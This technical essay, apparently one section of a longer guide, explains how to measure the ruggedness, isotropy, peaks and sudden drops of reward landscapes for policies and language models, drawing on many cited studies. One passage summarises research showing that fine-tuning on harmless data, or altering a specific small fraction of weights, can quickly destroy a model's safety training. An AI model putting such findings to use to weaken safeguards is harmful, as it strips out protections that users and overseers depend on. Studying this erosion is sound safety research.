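A fixed set of prompts gives the landscape for those prompts, and its fine structure can vanish in J_φ, which averages over the full distribution. As the weights change, the answer to one prompt may suddenly go from good to bad. With 50 prompts, this lowers the average score by a fiftieth of that prompt's drop, which may be clearly visible. Over the full distribution, such changes happen at different weights for different prompts, and together they may average out to a gentle slope.

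A second sample of prompts can expose this structure, but scoring the same prompts again can't, because the structure repeats exactly. The experimenter scores every point on two separate samples, A and B, then computes the covariance between the A score at one point and the B score s steps later. The peculiarities of the two samples are unrelated, so on average this covariance equals ρ(s)V, even at s = 0. Dividing by its value at s = 0 gives ρ(s) without the noise factor. The two samples can be halves of the existing prompt set, so the check needs no additional evaluations.

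### Noise or a real discontinuity

A fitted nugget combines evaluation noise with any real structure finer than one step. To separate them, the noise can be estimated by scoring about a hundred points twice, with fresh prompts and seeds each time. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the noise variance, v/m. If the fitted nugget has a variance of 3 and the repeats give 1, the remaining 2 comes from real structure. The repeats should cover the whole region because the noise can vary with θ. With right-or-wrong scoring, for example, v is 0.25 for a policy that is right half the time but about 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time.

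Timing alone can sometimes distinguish ruggedness from evaluation noise. *Analysis of the evolution of resistance to multiple antibiotics* attributes fluctuations in bacterial drug resistance to measurement error because the fluctuations happened faster than the bacteria were acquiring mutations.

To find out what the real part consists of, look at the average squared difference between two points as the distance d between them shrinks:

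- On a smooth landscape it falls in proportion to d².
- If the landscape has scattered jumps, it falls in proportion to d, because halving the distance halves the chance that a jump lies in between.
- Noise leaves it at 2v/m however close the points are.

In a continuous but jagged landscape, such as one with correlation exp(−d/ℓ), the correlation also falls in proportion to d for small d. You can distinguish it from a landscape with jumps by taking two neighbouring points with very different values and repeatedly halving the interval between them. The difference in value shrinks if the change is continuous, but a jump keeps its full height.

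Wang and colleagues use a related test in their work on fractal landscapes. They sample policies around θ₀ with spread σ and plot the logarithm of the variance of J against the logarithm of σ. A slope near 2 or above indicates that J is smooth around θ₀, and a lower slope indicates that J isn't differentiable there. The slope was 1.98 for balancing a pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated the exponent p, which is half the slope, at 0.43, so the slope was about 0.86.

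They switched off the policy's randomness for these measurements. On the pendulum task, single runs of the random policy gave a jagged curve, even though the deterministic policy's curve was nearly straight. With noisy scores, the variance stops falling at v/m and the slope drops towards zero, so the experimenter has to subtract v/m from the variance before fitting the slope. But not all fine structure is noise. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) shows fractal landscapes in several tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, where a small change in the weights can change J significantly.

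### How many evaluations to budget for

The total number of evaluations is

anchors × walks per anchor × steps per walk × evaluations per step.

The running example needs 35,000 steps per anchor for a standard error of 10%, which ten walks of 3,500 steps provide. With five anchors and three evaluations per step, the total is 525,000 evaluations. This is large but not unusual. At each checkpoint, Dailey and colleagues scored 300 perturbed models at each of nine perturbation sizes on 800 problems, or about 2.2 million answers.

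One walk of 3,500 steps contains much less information than 3,500 independent points, because each value mostly repeats the one before. For estimating the average of an AR(1) process, T correlated values are worth about T(1 − ρ(1))/(1 + ρ(1)) independent ones. With ρ(1) = 0.98, each walk is worth about 35 independent values. Error bars computed as if the steps were independent will be far too narrow, which resampling whole walks avoids.

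For a fixed number of evaluations, testing more steps is usually better than measuring each value more precisely. In the example, raising m from 3 to 9 lowers the steps needed from about 35,000 to 25,000 but more than doubles the number of answers. Relying on averaging instead of fitting a nugget would take about 4,000 evaluations at each of 10,000 steps, or 40 million per anchor.

If all the walks use the same prompts, adding steps doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Accounting for differences between regions requires more anchors. *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution* warns that uneven landscapes may require measurements from more starting points.

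### The landscape an optimiser sees

A very precise measurement may describe a different surface from the one the optimiser climbs. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) plotted reward surfaces for simulated robots on a 31 by 31 grid, with 200,000 samples at each point. Each surface took about 190 million samples, whereas the policy had trained on one million. They trained it with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that by default estimates each gradient from 64 samples. They object that such plots show the true objective, while PPO works from a coarse approximation of it. PPO also climbs a surrogate objective, which widens the gap.

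Their objection is a good one, but it doesn't justify measuring ruggedness with 64 samples, because evaluation noise affects an optimiser differently from real ruggedness. Fresh noise pushes the optimiser in a different direction at each step, so the errors partly cancel over time, while a local peak pulls it the same way every time. Schneider and colleagues also found that more accurate gradients didn't reliably go with better learning. On one target-reaching task, the better-performing versions had less accurate gradient estimates.

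For ES, the cost of noise is easy to calculate. If the surface is locally a straight slope, Dailey and colleagues' formula for the expected useful part of an update becomes

α √(V/(V + v/m)),

where V is now the variance of the true scores among the perturbed copies. When noise cuts every correlation to a quarter, ES therefore still makes half of its noiseless progress per step. An apparent correlation length of 0.7 steps would wrongly suggest that nearby samples are almost useless.

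Noise can do more damage to a hill climber that moves to whichever neighbour scores best. Levitan and Kauffman point out in *Adaptive Walks with Noisy Fitness Measurements* that errors can make it ignore a better candidate or accept a worse one. But some noise can help a hill climber escape local optima. Sudholt proved this for one rugged landscape, where randomly altering each candidate before scoring it blurs the landscape and exposes the underlying gradient.

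The most useful report gives V, v and the noise-corrected correlation length separately, so readers can calculate the effect of noise for any batch size. It should also say whether training reuses a fixed set of prompts, as Dailey and colleagues' ES runs did with their 800 problems. If so, training climbs the landscape defined by those prompts, including any fine structure that would disappear over the full distribution.

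## Test whether the landscape is isotropic

Even a long walk covers almost none of a network's weight space. Treating its correlation length as a property of the whole landscape therefore requires Weinberger's assumption of statistical isotropy, under which the walk's values have the same mean, variance and correlation at each lag wherever it starts. In *Set-based Multiobjective Fitness Landscapes*, Verel, Liefooghe and Dhaenens (2011) state this condition in a form that an experimenter can check. The estimated autocorrelations should be nearly the same whatever the starting point and whichever neighbours the walk picks.

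The calculation assumes isotropy in two places. First, the autocorrelation estimator uses a single average and a single variance, and pools pairs of values from all parts of the walk, which makes sense only if the values have the same statistical properties throughout. Second, the conversion from steps to distance assigns the same correlation to any two points a distance d apart, wherever they are.

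Pooling unlike regions can produce a number that fits none of them. Suppose the correlation length τ is 200 steps in half of the sampled area and 2 steps in the other half, with equal means and variances. The average lag-one correlation is 0.80, which gives a pooled τ of 4.5 steps. Differences in the mean cause the opposite error, making values look more correlated than they are. If values are uncorrelated within each half, with variance 1, but average 0 in one half and 2 in the other, the pooled correlation between points in the same half is 0.5 at every lag.

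Taking many short walks from random starts avoids relying on a single route. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) used 20,000 walks of 35 steps for each setting of an artificial landscape of letter strings. This gives a fair average over the landscape but can still hide differences between regions. This method also needs a sensible way to draw the starts. That is easy for strings, but randomly drawn network weights give untrained policies.

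### Places and directions

Directional isotropy is the separate assumption that the landscape varies equally fast in every direction. A random walk can't check it because its steps go in all directions and the result is an average over them.

A corrugated roof with irregular ridges satisfies only statistical isotropy. Long walks have the same statistics from any start, even though the height changes across the ridges but not along them. In countryside with round hills that are a kilometre wide in the west and ten metres wide in the east, directional isotropy holds within each part because neither has a special direction. Statistical isotropy fails because a walk that starts in the west has a much longer correlation length than one that starts in the east.

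A landscape can also violate both. *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2014) studies a biological model called Rough Mount Fuji, in which fitness has a random component and a component that falls steadily with distance from one reference sequence. The number of steps in an uphill walk should be proportional to its starting distance from the reference if the slope is steep, but should hardly depend on that distance if the slope is very shallow. A trained policy is similar to the reference sequence because training has already moved it to an unusually high point.

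### Why trained networks break both

The landscape around a trained policy differs from the landscape around most other points in weight space, and it changes as training moves the policy. A correlation length measured at one checkpoint may therefore not apply at the next.

Networks also have rescaling symmetries. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero, you can multiply all the weights entering a unit by 10 and divide all the weights leaving it by 10 without changing the network's output. Attention layers in language models have a similar symmetry, because attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices.

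Such a symmetry breaks both assumptions in the earlier example, a policy that depends only on the product uv of two weights. At (1, 1), small changes in u and v affect the product equally. At (10, 0.1), which gives the same behaviour, a change in v has 100 times the effect of the same change in u, so directional isotropy fails there. Statistical isotropy also fails, because walks of the same step length from the two settings produce different statistics.

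The reward may also depend on only a few directions in weight space, which can distort the correlation length far more than sampling error would.

### Ten directions in a million

In an invented landscape with 1,000,000 weights, the reward changes along only 10 directions. For two points separated by a distance d along those directions, the correlation between their rewards is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), with ℓ = 1.

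A random displacement spreads its squared length almost evenly over all the directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove the general result: a random direction in n dimensions has about d/n of its squared length in any fixed set of d directions. Here the share is 10/1,000,000, or 1/100,000. A displacement of total length d therefore moves the policy only d/√100,000 along the sensitive directions, and its correlation is close to

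exp(−d²/(2 × 100,000 × ℓ²)).

This has the same form as before, but with a correlation length of ℓ√100,000, so random displacements overstate the correlation length along the sensitive directions by a factor of about 316.

The error matters for any optimiser that can find the sensitive directions. A random step of length 1 leaves the correlation at 0.999995, whereas one of the same length along a sensitive direction lowers it to 0.61. Even an update with just 1% of its squared length in the sensitive directions has a correlation length of 10, 32 times shorter than the random-direction figure.

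If every direction i has its own length ℓ_i, and the correlation is the product of one such factor per direction, random displacements measure

1/ℓ_random² = average of 1/ℓ_i² over all directions.

Many slightly sensitive directions can together outweigh a few very sensitive ones. If the other 999,990 directions each have a length of 100 instead of being flat, ℓ_random falls from 316 to 95, even though the landscape along the ten sensitive directions is unchanged. About ten elevenths of the average now comes from directions that hardly matter individually.

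### Do language models look like this?

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that a small set of high-curvature directions governs how the reward changes during fine-tuning, and that the size of this set doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weights. They tested this mainly indirectly. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, they made batches of 240 randomly perturbed copies, scored every copy on the same 320 questions, and computed the expected improvement from the best of N copies. On mathematics, science and sentence-completion questions, the improvement levelled off at about 30 to 40 copies, whatever the size of the model. They argue that larger models would need more copies if improvement depended on finding a single rare direction.

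That does count against a needle in a haystack, but it doesn't show that only a few directions matter. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, prove that when the score is locally a straight slope a, the expected improvement from the best of N copies is about

σ‖a‖√(2 ln N).

The result doesn't depend on the total number of weights or on how many of them the slope involves. A random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the slope, but its length grows as the square root of the number of weights, and the two effects cancel. The levelling off is weak evidence too, because with normally distributed scores, going from 30 copies to 50 raises the expected maximum by only 10% in any number of dimensions. Liang and colleagues themselves point out that such diminishing returns are generic.

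Their other main observation is that training reward often rises, peaks and then declines when the settings stay fixed. This happened with both ES and GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They reproduce the pattern in a model with 128 directions, of which 16 have curvature 1 and 112 have curvature 0.05. Training progresses quickly along the 16 steep directions, while noise builds up slowly along the other 112 and eventually lowers the reward. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on curvatures of different sizes, not on there being only a few steep directions. Their formula implies that with small steps, every curved direction, steep or shallow, eventually lowers the reward by about the same amount, so the 112 shallow directions account for seven eighths of the final loss of reward.

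Liang and colleagues provide more direct support by estimating curvature on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They calculated the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the curvatures along perpendicular directions. It equals 10 if ten directions have equal curvature and the rest have none. On the ES-smoothed reward, this ratio fell as the models grew. This result covers only one task, though, and they don't claim that larger models have lower-dimensional landscapes.

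Research on fine-tuning in small subspaces supports the same conclusion. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting all the weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes these as random subspaces and cites a later result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters. In three dimensions, a random line will often hit a surface but almost never a curve. Similarly, if small random slices of weight space usually contain a good solution, the good solutions must extend in nearly every direction, so most directions around them can't matter much.

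In models with billions of weights, however, it is easy to find low-dimensional structure that isn't there. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated how many directions the gradients of Qwen models occupied, then repeated the analysis with each gradient replaced by a random vector of the same length. For a 3-billion-weight model, the real gradients occupied clearly fewer directions than the random vectors. For a 7-billion-weight model, the two estimates were nearly equal, so the apparent low dimension could have come entirely from the small number of samples.

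### Training doesn't move at random

Springer and colleagues use random directions as a null model for a practical question: why does fine-tuning on harmless data damage a model's safety training? They define the damage as a drop in the log-probability of the desired responses. If the starting model is optimal for those responses, this drop equals the KL divergence from the original model, which for a small weight change Δθ is approximately

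½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. A random step of length η would raise the loss by η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues, where n is the number of weights. Since n is in the billions, unrelated fine-tuning should be harmless.

The landscape in fine-tuning is often not isotropic. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals of harmful requests dropped sharply within five gradient steps on ordinary instruction data. In another study they cite, altering a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety behaviour, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. They also prove that training can bend towards sensitive directions even if its first step avoids them. Under their conditions, the damage initially grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

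Their own experiments offer partial support. They fine-tuned two models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights on seven datasets and calculated how far each update moved along the directions that F marks as sensitive. When all the weights were trainable, this score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones. It did not do so for LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. They also report that F's eigenvalues fall off steeply, but they estimated F from 100 responses in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If each response supplied one gradient, at most 100 eigenvalues could be nonzero, and the small sample would account for some of the steepness. A comparison with random vectors, like Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's, would show how much.

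The sensitive directions can also change quickly. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained a small transformer with about 500,000 weights on four tasks, such as sorting and copying digits, then overtrained it on one task until it forgot another. They retrained it on the original mixture and tracked the main directions of the forgotten task's gradients. After 100 steps, the overlap between these directions and the original ones had fallen from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17. Ordinary retraining restored accuracy on the forgotten task to 0.30, but retraining confined to the original directions reached only 0.10.

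They then used random search to compare subspaces, keeping all perturbations the same length. The best perturbation improved accuracy on the forgotten sorting task by 0.090 within the space of the first ten or so retraining steps, by 0.059 within the main gradient directions, and by 0.003 when all directions were allowed. So useful directions did exist, and the early path of training located them better than a single snapshot of the gradients did.

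None of these studies used a learned reward model as the objective. Their results make it unsafe to assume by default that a reward model's landscape is isotropic, but they don't provide a correction factor for anisotropy.

### How to test the assumptions

The experimenter repeats the measurement at several anchors, including the starting model, some intermediate checkpoints and the final model, and estimates the mean, variance and correlation length τ at each, using the same step size and prompts. If each estimate of τ has a standard error of 10%, two estimates of the same true value will differ by more than about 28% only one time in twenty. Anchors along a training run are usually the places that matter, though they are not a random sample of weight space.

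**One test compares the two halves of a walk.** If the mean falls from the first half to the second, or the correlations change by more than their sampling error, the landscape is not statistically isotropic. The test requires a free walk, because a walk that is pulled back to its anchor and starts from its stationary distribution has the same expected statistics in both halves on any landscape. A mismatch in such a walk shows only that it is too short. The test can't detect directional differences, because both halves consist of random steps.

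**Compare directions.** Starting from one anchor, move the same total distance along several random directions, along an estimated gradient, and along the actual update from this checkpoint to a later one. Equal length is essential, since an unscaled gradient and a random vector can differ in length by orders of magnitude. For each direction δ, scoring the policy on both sides of the anchor separates slope from curvature:

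slope part = ½[J(θ + δ) − J(θ − δ)]

curvature part = ½[J(θ + δ) + J(θ − δ) − 2J(θ)].

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko applied this probe to the loss of a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The slope part dominated at perturbations of about 0.0001 per weight, and the curvature part dominated at larger sizes. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, curvature dominated at every size they tried. The test should therefore cover several distances. If the curvature part is many times larger along the actual update than along random directions, a random walk will overestimate the correlation length along the training path.

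The variation in curvature across random directions can be used to estimate the participation ratio, which is the effective number of sensitive directions. In a high-dimensional space, the relative variance of the curvature part across random directions is 2 divided by this ratio. In the example with ten equally sensitive directions, the curvature varies by about 45% from one random direction to the next, compared with 0.14% if there were a million. About 50 random directions are enough to estimate a participation ratio of 10 to within roughly a quarter, if the experimenter first subtracts the variance due to evaluation noise. The estimate doesn't identify the sensitive directions, and it can be misleading if positive and negative curvatures cancel in the average.

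### Measure each direction or group separately

If directional isotropy fails, the simplest replacement for a single length is a separate length for each group of weights, such as each layer. To measure a group's length, the walk changes only the weights in that group. This can show, for example, that the reward is ten times more sensitive to the last layers than to the first.

The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of groups. At the earlier budget of 105,000 evaluations per anchor, a network with 30 layers would need about 3.2 million. Measuring layers separately also misses interactions between them, and the differences within a layer may be as large as those between layers. According to *CurvZO* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models without gradients, curvature varies so much between individual parameters that the method should direct most of its perturbations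 to a tiny subset of them.

Scaling each group's perturbation to the size of its weights also helps. In the uv policy, with each weight as its own group, a 10% change in v changes the product by 10% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the difference caused by rescaling disappears. This requires no extra computation, but it doesn't correct for symmetries in which weights within a single group offset one another.

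Measuring a correlation length along one direction takes fewer evaluations, because the experimenter can score evenly spaced points on a line. However, a line a few correlation lengths long contains very few independent values, and a longer line may reach broken policies. Averaging over parallel lines from nearby anchors helps. The results also go out of date. In Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's small transformer, directions measured at one checkpoint would have been largely obsolete 100 steps later.

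### Measure distance by behaviour

The other replacement keeps a single length but uses KL divergence to measure distance by how much the policy's output probabilities change. Two weight settings with identical behaviour are then at distance zero, so the rescaling problem disappears.

For small changes, this is the Fisher matrix again. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that at the reference policy the KL divergence has zero slope and its curvature is the Fisher matrix. KL therefore grows with the square of a small weight change, and √(2 KL) behaves like an ordinary length. In the example with ten sensitive directions, suppose the policy's behaviour also depends only on those ten directions, and equally on each. A random step of length 316 and a sensitive step of length 1 then have about the same behavioural length, so measuring steps by behavioural length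 removes the factor of 316.

Behaviour can change without affecting the reward. For example, a policy that rewords its answers has a nonzero KL divergence from the original even if every score stays the same. Measuring distance by behaviour removes the differences that come from how the network represents a policy, but the reward can still change faster along some changes in behaviour than along others.

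It also requires more computation. To estimate the KL divergence between two policies, the experimenter samples responses from one and calculates their probabilities under both. Measuring it for only a few hundred pairs of points at several lags, and using the results to convert steps into behavioural distance, takes less computation than measuring every pair at every lag. The estimate depends on the prompts, since two policies may agree on mathematics and differ on medical advice. Small differences per token also add up, so long responses produce a large divergence. KL is unsuitable for a policy that always picks the most probable token, because a single changed choice makes the divergence infinite.

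### When the isotropic average is the right one

Some optimisers perturb the weights equally in every direction. ES does this at each update. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes RandOpt as adding random noise of several sizes to copies of a pretrained model, scoring them on a few examples, and filtering them by score. For both methods, the random-direction correlation length indicates how closely the perturbed copies' rewards will resemble the original's.

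The example with a million weights shows why a directional length would be the wrong choice here. With σ = 0.1 per weight, a perturbation has a total length of 100 but moves the policy only about 0.32 along the sensitive directions. Their length is 1, so the copies remain well correlated with the original. Dividing 100 by the isotropic length of 316 gives the same 0.32, while dividing it by the directional length of 1 would make the perturbation look far too large.

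The average also helps explain how ES can tolerate updates that are almost entirely noise. Dailey and colleagues found that an update achieves its full improvement once the noise is small enough to avoid a significant penalty from curvature. Since the noise points in random directions, this penalty depends on the average curvature. But the useful part of the update follows the slope, and the isotropic average is a poor guide to how far it can safely go.

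Over many updates, the useful part grows relative to the noise. If it always pointed the same way, it would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while independent noise would grow only as the square root. Dailey and colleagues' ratio of noise to useful part, 15,000 to 1 for a single update, would fall to 750 to 1 after 400 updates. An isotropic length that is right for choosing σ can therefore be much too long for the path of a whole training run.

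Liang and colleagues show that the noise in policy-gradient updates has a structure similar to the Fisher matrix, which concentrates it in directions that change the output probabilities. The isotropic average is therefore wrong even for the noise, so the correlation length for a policy-gradient method should be measured using its own updates, at the checkpoints where it makes them.

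## Look for separate peaks, traps and sudden drops

Even an accurate correlation length doesn't tell the experimenter how many peaks a landscape has. Take two invented landscapes whose only parameter θ is an angle, so that moving far enough leads back to the start:

f(θ) = cos θ + 0.4 cos 2θ

g(θ) = cos θ + 0.4 sin 2θ.

They have the same variance, and in both of them the correlation between points a distance d apart is

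ρ(d) = (cos d + 0.16 cos 2d)/1.16,

which falls to 1/e at 1.04 radians. But g has one peak and f has two. The best point of f has a value of 1.4, and on the opposite side of the circle there is a second peak with a value of only −0.6. An optimiser that takes small uphill steps from a random start ends on the lower peak about 29% of the time. Both functions add a fast wave to a slow one. The autocorrelation depends only on the size of each wave, whereas the number of peaks also depends on how the waves line up.

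One way to look for peaks is to plot the landscape. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compared training a policy network to control simulated bodies with choosing the torques for every time step directly. The policy landscapes had far fewer visible peaks, and their optima looked almost spherical. But each plot was centred on an optimum that the optimiser had already found, so it could not show peaks elsewhere.

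### Climb repeatedly from different starts

A more direct method is to run the same optimiser from many random starts until the reward stops rising, then count the distinct endpoints. The fraction of runs that reach an endpoint no other run reached estimates the chance that one more run will find a new endpoint. If 30 of 50 runs reach such an endpoint, that chance is about 60%, and the count probably omits most of the peaks.

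A peak's basin is the set of starting points from which a climb leads to that peak. Repeated climbs find peaks with large basins. They tend to miss peaks with small basins, but an optimiser with similar starting points will seldom reach those either.

Symmetry can inflate the number of peaks found. Reordering the ten units in a hidden layer gives about 3.6 million weight settings with identical behaviour, and each would count as a separate peak. Comparing the endpoints of optimisation runs by their outputs instead of their weights avoids this. Telling a peak from a stall is harder, because an optimiser can also stop where the objective is flat or where noise hides the slope.

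### A landscape with every policy checked

Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, distinguished peaks from stalls by studying policies simple enough to enumerate. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks the answer, with no learned reward model. In their tasks, the policy reads T symbols one at a time and emits a token after each. It earns a reward of 1 only if the last token is the correct product of the whole sequence under a fixed multiplication table. In the simplest task, the symbols are bits and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd.

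The policy is a lookup table instead of a network. Each cell holds the token to emit for one combination of current symbol, previous token and position. With eight bits, the table has 30 cells, so there are 2^30, or about 1.1 billion, deterministic policies. Policies that pick tokens at random add no further peaks, because the average reward is linear in each cell's probabilities. If a cell's token is random at a local maximum, every token it could emit must give the same average reward, so always emitting one of them leaves the reward unchanged.

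The analysis borrows from the physics of spin glasses, which are systems of many magnets with conflicting interactions. Each cell plays the part of a magnet, and a higher reward corresponds to a lower energy. Rubin and Ringel call a policy trapped if it meets two conditions:

- No change to a single cell raises the reward.
- No series of single-cell changes that leave the reward unchanged leads to a policy from which such an improvement is possible.

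The second condition matters because a policy on a plateau may have no better neighbour and still be able to walk to an exit.

Rubin and Ringel prove that if the input symbols are independent and uniformly random, this basic setup has no traps, meaning that any policy can reach a perfect reward through single-cell changes that never lower the reward. Suppose two inputs with different running products lead to the same token, so that later steps can't depend on which input occurred. The number of tokens equals the number of possible products, so some other token must be unused. Changing what the policy does after an unused token doesn't affect the reward, so single-cell changes can first set the right continuation for that token and then switch one of the inputs to it.

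Correlated inputs break this argument. Rubin and Ringel made each bit repeat the previous one with probability 0.9, then checked every policy:

| Bits | Policies | Local maxima | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | 648 | 8 |
| 6 | 4.2 million | 141,280 | 160 |
| 8 | 1.1 billion | 35,307,392 | 2,432 |

All the traps are shortcut policies that ignore one or two of the bits. They still score 0.90 or 0.82 because a bit usually matches its neighbour. For a policy to escape a trap, its score must first drop by 0.026 to 0.04.

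With eight bits, only one local maximum in 14,500 is a trap, but a random search that changed one cell at a time ended in a trap in about one of every eight runs. The traps have very large basins, so the number of peaks is a poor guide to how often an optimiser gets stuck. Removing the correlation between inputs removed every trap.

The same experiments show that counting the endpoints of training runs can suggest many peaks that don't exist. On tasks with independent inputs, the random search reached a perfect reward in all 268 runs. An idealised version of RLVR training, with exact averages in place of samples, did so in all 100 runs on the bit task but in only 40 of 168 runs on the others. Rubin and Ringel attribute the stalls to how the two methods treat ties. The search moves freely among policies with equal rewards, whereas RLVR spreads its probability evenly over tied tokens and stays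 there.

The researchers also tried a table shared by all positions, and all 12 searches got stuck at rewards between 0.83 and 0.976. For ten of them, the researchers examined every policy reachable through equal-reward changes and confirmed that none led to a higher reward. The other two searches hit a cap of 100,000 policies.

It is unclear which version is closer to a language model. A transformer, the usual network for language models, applies the same weights at every position, like the shared table. But it also receives position information, and Rubin and Ringel trained a small transformer to reproduce tables that differ by position. An experimenter can show that a stalled policy isn't at a peak by finding a better neighbour, but can't prove by search that none exists, because no one can examine every equal-reward neighbour in a network with continuous weights.

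### Follow the gradient and record where it vanishes

The gradient is zero at a smooth peak, so one way to find peaks is to look for points where it is nearly zero. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) did this in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* for classification networks, which are trained to minimise an error called the loss. They sampled points by walking through the space of network weights. At each step, the gradient set only the direction in which each weight moved, and the distance was a random number between zero and a maximum ε. This randomness kept the walk from settling at the first minimum. They plotted the loss at each point against the length of the gradient, then used second derivatives to classify the points with near-zero gradient as minima, maxima or saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

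One of their tasks was XOR, in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. With two hidden units in a single layer, the walks found four attractors, three of them local minima. With 20 units, there were no local minima left. Adding layers didn't change the number of attractors, but it made the surface around them much steeper.

These counts depend on the step size. For a network with one hidden layer of four units, walks with ε = 0.02 found three attractors and walks with ε = 0.2 found two. Bosman and colleagues also identify attractors by their loss, so two minima with equal losses count as one. This avoids the symmetry problem but also merges solutions that behave differently.

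On a policy, the walk should move each weight in the direction that raises the reward. Noise is a bigger difficulty. The gradient is estimated from sampled responses, so its squared length is too large on average by the variance of the noise, and the plot would have no points near zero, even at a peak. Using the dot product of two gradient estimates from separate batches instead removes this bias. A network with a billion weights also has about 5 × 10^17 second derivatives, far too many to compute in full.

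### Compare value with distance from the best policy

Fitness–distance correlation measures whether values tend to rise towards the best known policy. The experimenter samples policies, records each one's value and distance from the best known policy, and computes the correlation between the two. When higher values are better, a correlation of −1 is ideal. A correlation near zero means the values give little overall guidance towards the best known policy, and a positive one means values tend to rise with distance from it.

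This correlation doesn't count peaks. Of the two landscapes on the circle, f has two peaks and a correlation of −0.92, while g has one peak and a correlation of −0.82. So f looks easier by this measure, even though a small-step optimiser can get stuck on it. The second peak of f is shallow and barely affects the average, whereas g is lopsided, so points equally far from its peak can have very different values.

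The best neural policy is unknown, so distances are measured from the best one found so far. A copy of that policy with its hidden units reordered is just as good, but may be far from it in weight space.

Random perturbations of a policy's many weights all have nearly the same length, so the experimenter has to sample at several radii to measure fitness–distance correlation. Even then, large random changes damage almost any well-trained policy, so the correlation will usually be strongly negative whether or not there are other peaks. It is better suited to detecting landscapes where values tend to rise with distance from a known good policy.

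### Measure the dip between two good policies

If two policies are on separate peaks, every path between them must go down and up again. The usual test follows the straight line

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂,

with α running from 0 to 1. The height of the barrier is the value of the worse endpoint minus the lowest value along the line.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, tried this on policies for two simulated walking robots, using pairs with similar returns (total rewards per episode). The line between policies from different training runs often crossed a deep valley, but there was typically no valley between policies from the same run, even though at least 100,000 updates separated them.

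A dip on a straight line doesn't prove that two peaks are separate, because a curved path may avoid it. Consider the landscape

J(x, y) = −(x² + y² − 1)².

Its highest points form a circular ridge that includes (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Along the straight line between these two points, the value drops to −1 at the centre, but along the circle it doesn't drop.

Two training runs may similarly produce networks that compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Halfway along the line between them, each unit's weights are the average of two unrelated sets, so the policy there may fail completely. This could explain some of the valleys between runs in the robot experiments.

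A better test uses a bent path, made by adding a movable point between the two policies and joining it to each with a straight segment. The experimenter adjusts the point to raise the lowest value along the path. On the circular ridge, the best single bend reduces the dip from 1 to 0.17, and more bends reduce it further. A path without a dip proves that the peaks are connected, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are separate, because the search may have missed it.

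A line with no visible dip also needs checking, because a narrow drop can fall between the tested points. Rubin and Ringel reduced this risk by removing all evaluation noise. They trained a transformer with 791,000 weights to copy successive lookup tables from successful searches, then measured its exact reward along the straight line from each set of weights to the next. On 159 of 180 lines, the reward never fell below its value at the lower endpoint, and the largest drop was 0.0022. At least for these small tasks, the routes to a perfect reward in the tables also existed in the network's weights.

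### Look for sudden drops after one update

Some drops are so narrow that a single update can land in one, and autocorrelation is bad at revealing them. If tiny pits, each 5 units deep, cover 1% of a smooth landscape with a standard deviation of 1, they add a variance of about 0.25, the same as a fine ripple with a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. Either one lowers the correlation between points slightly further apart than the width of a pit to about 0.8, even though the pits ruin about one policy in a hundred and the ripple barely affects an optimiser that takes long steps.

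Rahn and colleagues instead look at the whole distribution of returns after an update. They take a policy from a training run, update it once on a random batch of data, and record the new policy's return. They repeat this from the original policy with a new batch each time, and the recorded returns form the post-update return distribution. The simulator and the policies they score are deterministic, and every episode starts from the same state, so the spread comes from the landscape and not from evaluation noise.

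The main experiment covered 600 policies from three reinforcement learning algorithms, with 1,000 updates for each policy. Policies with similar average returns had very different spreads of returns. In "noisy neighbourhoods", the paper's term, one update could produce anything from normal performance to collapse. An update counted as a failure if its return was below half of the most common return. For some policies, roughly 10% of updates failed.

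Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies from the same neighbourhood and found that the failures were abrupt. Both kinds of policy collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. In one task the robot then fell, which ended the episode. In another it got stuck in a position where it earned almost nothing.

The straight lines between policies from the same run led from noisy neighbourhoods to quiet ones without crossing a valley. The paper therefore proposes finding such paths during training by rejecting updates that make the lower tail of the distribution worse.

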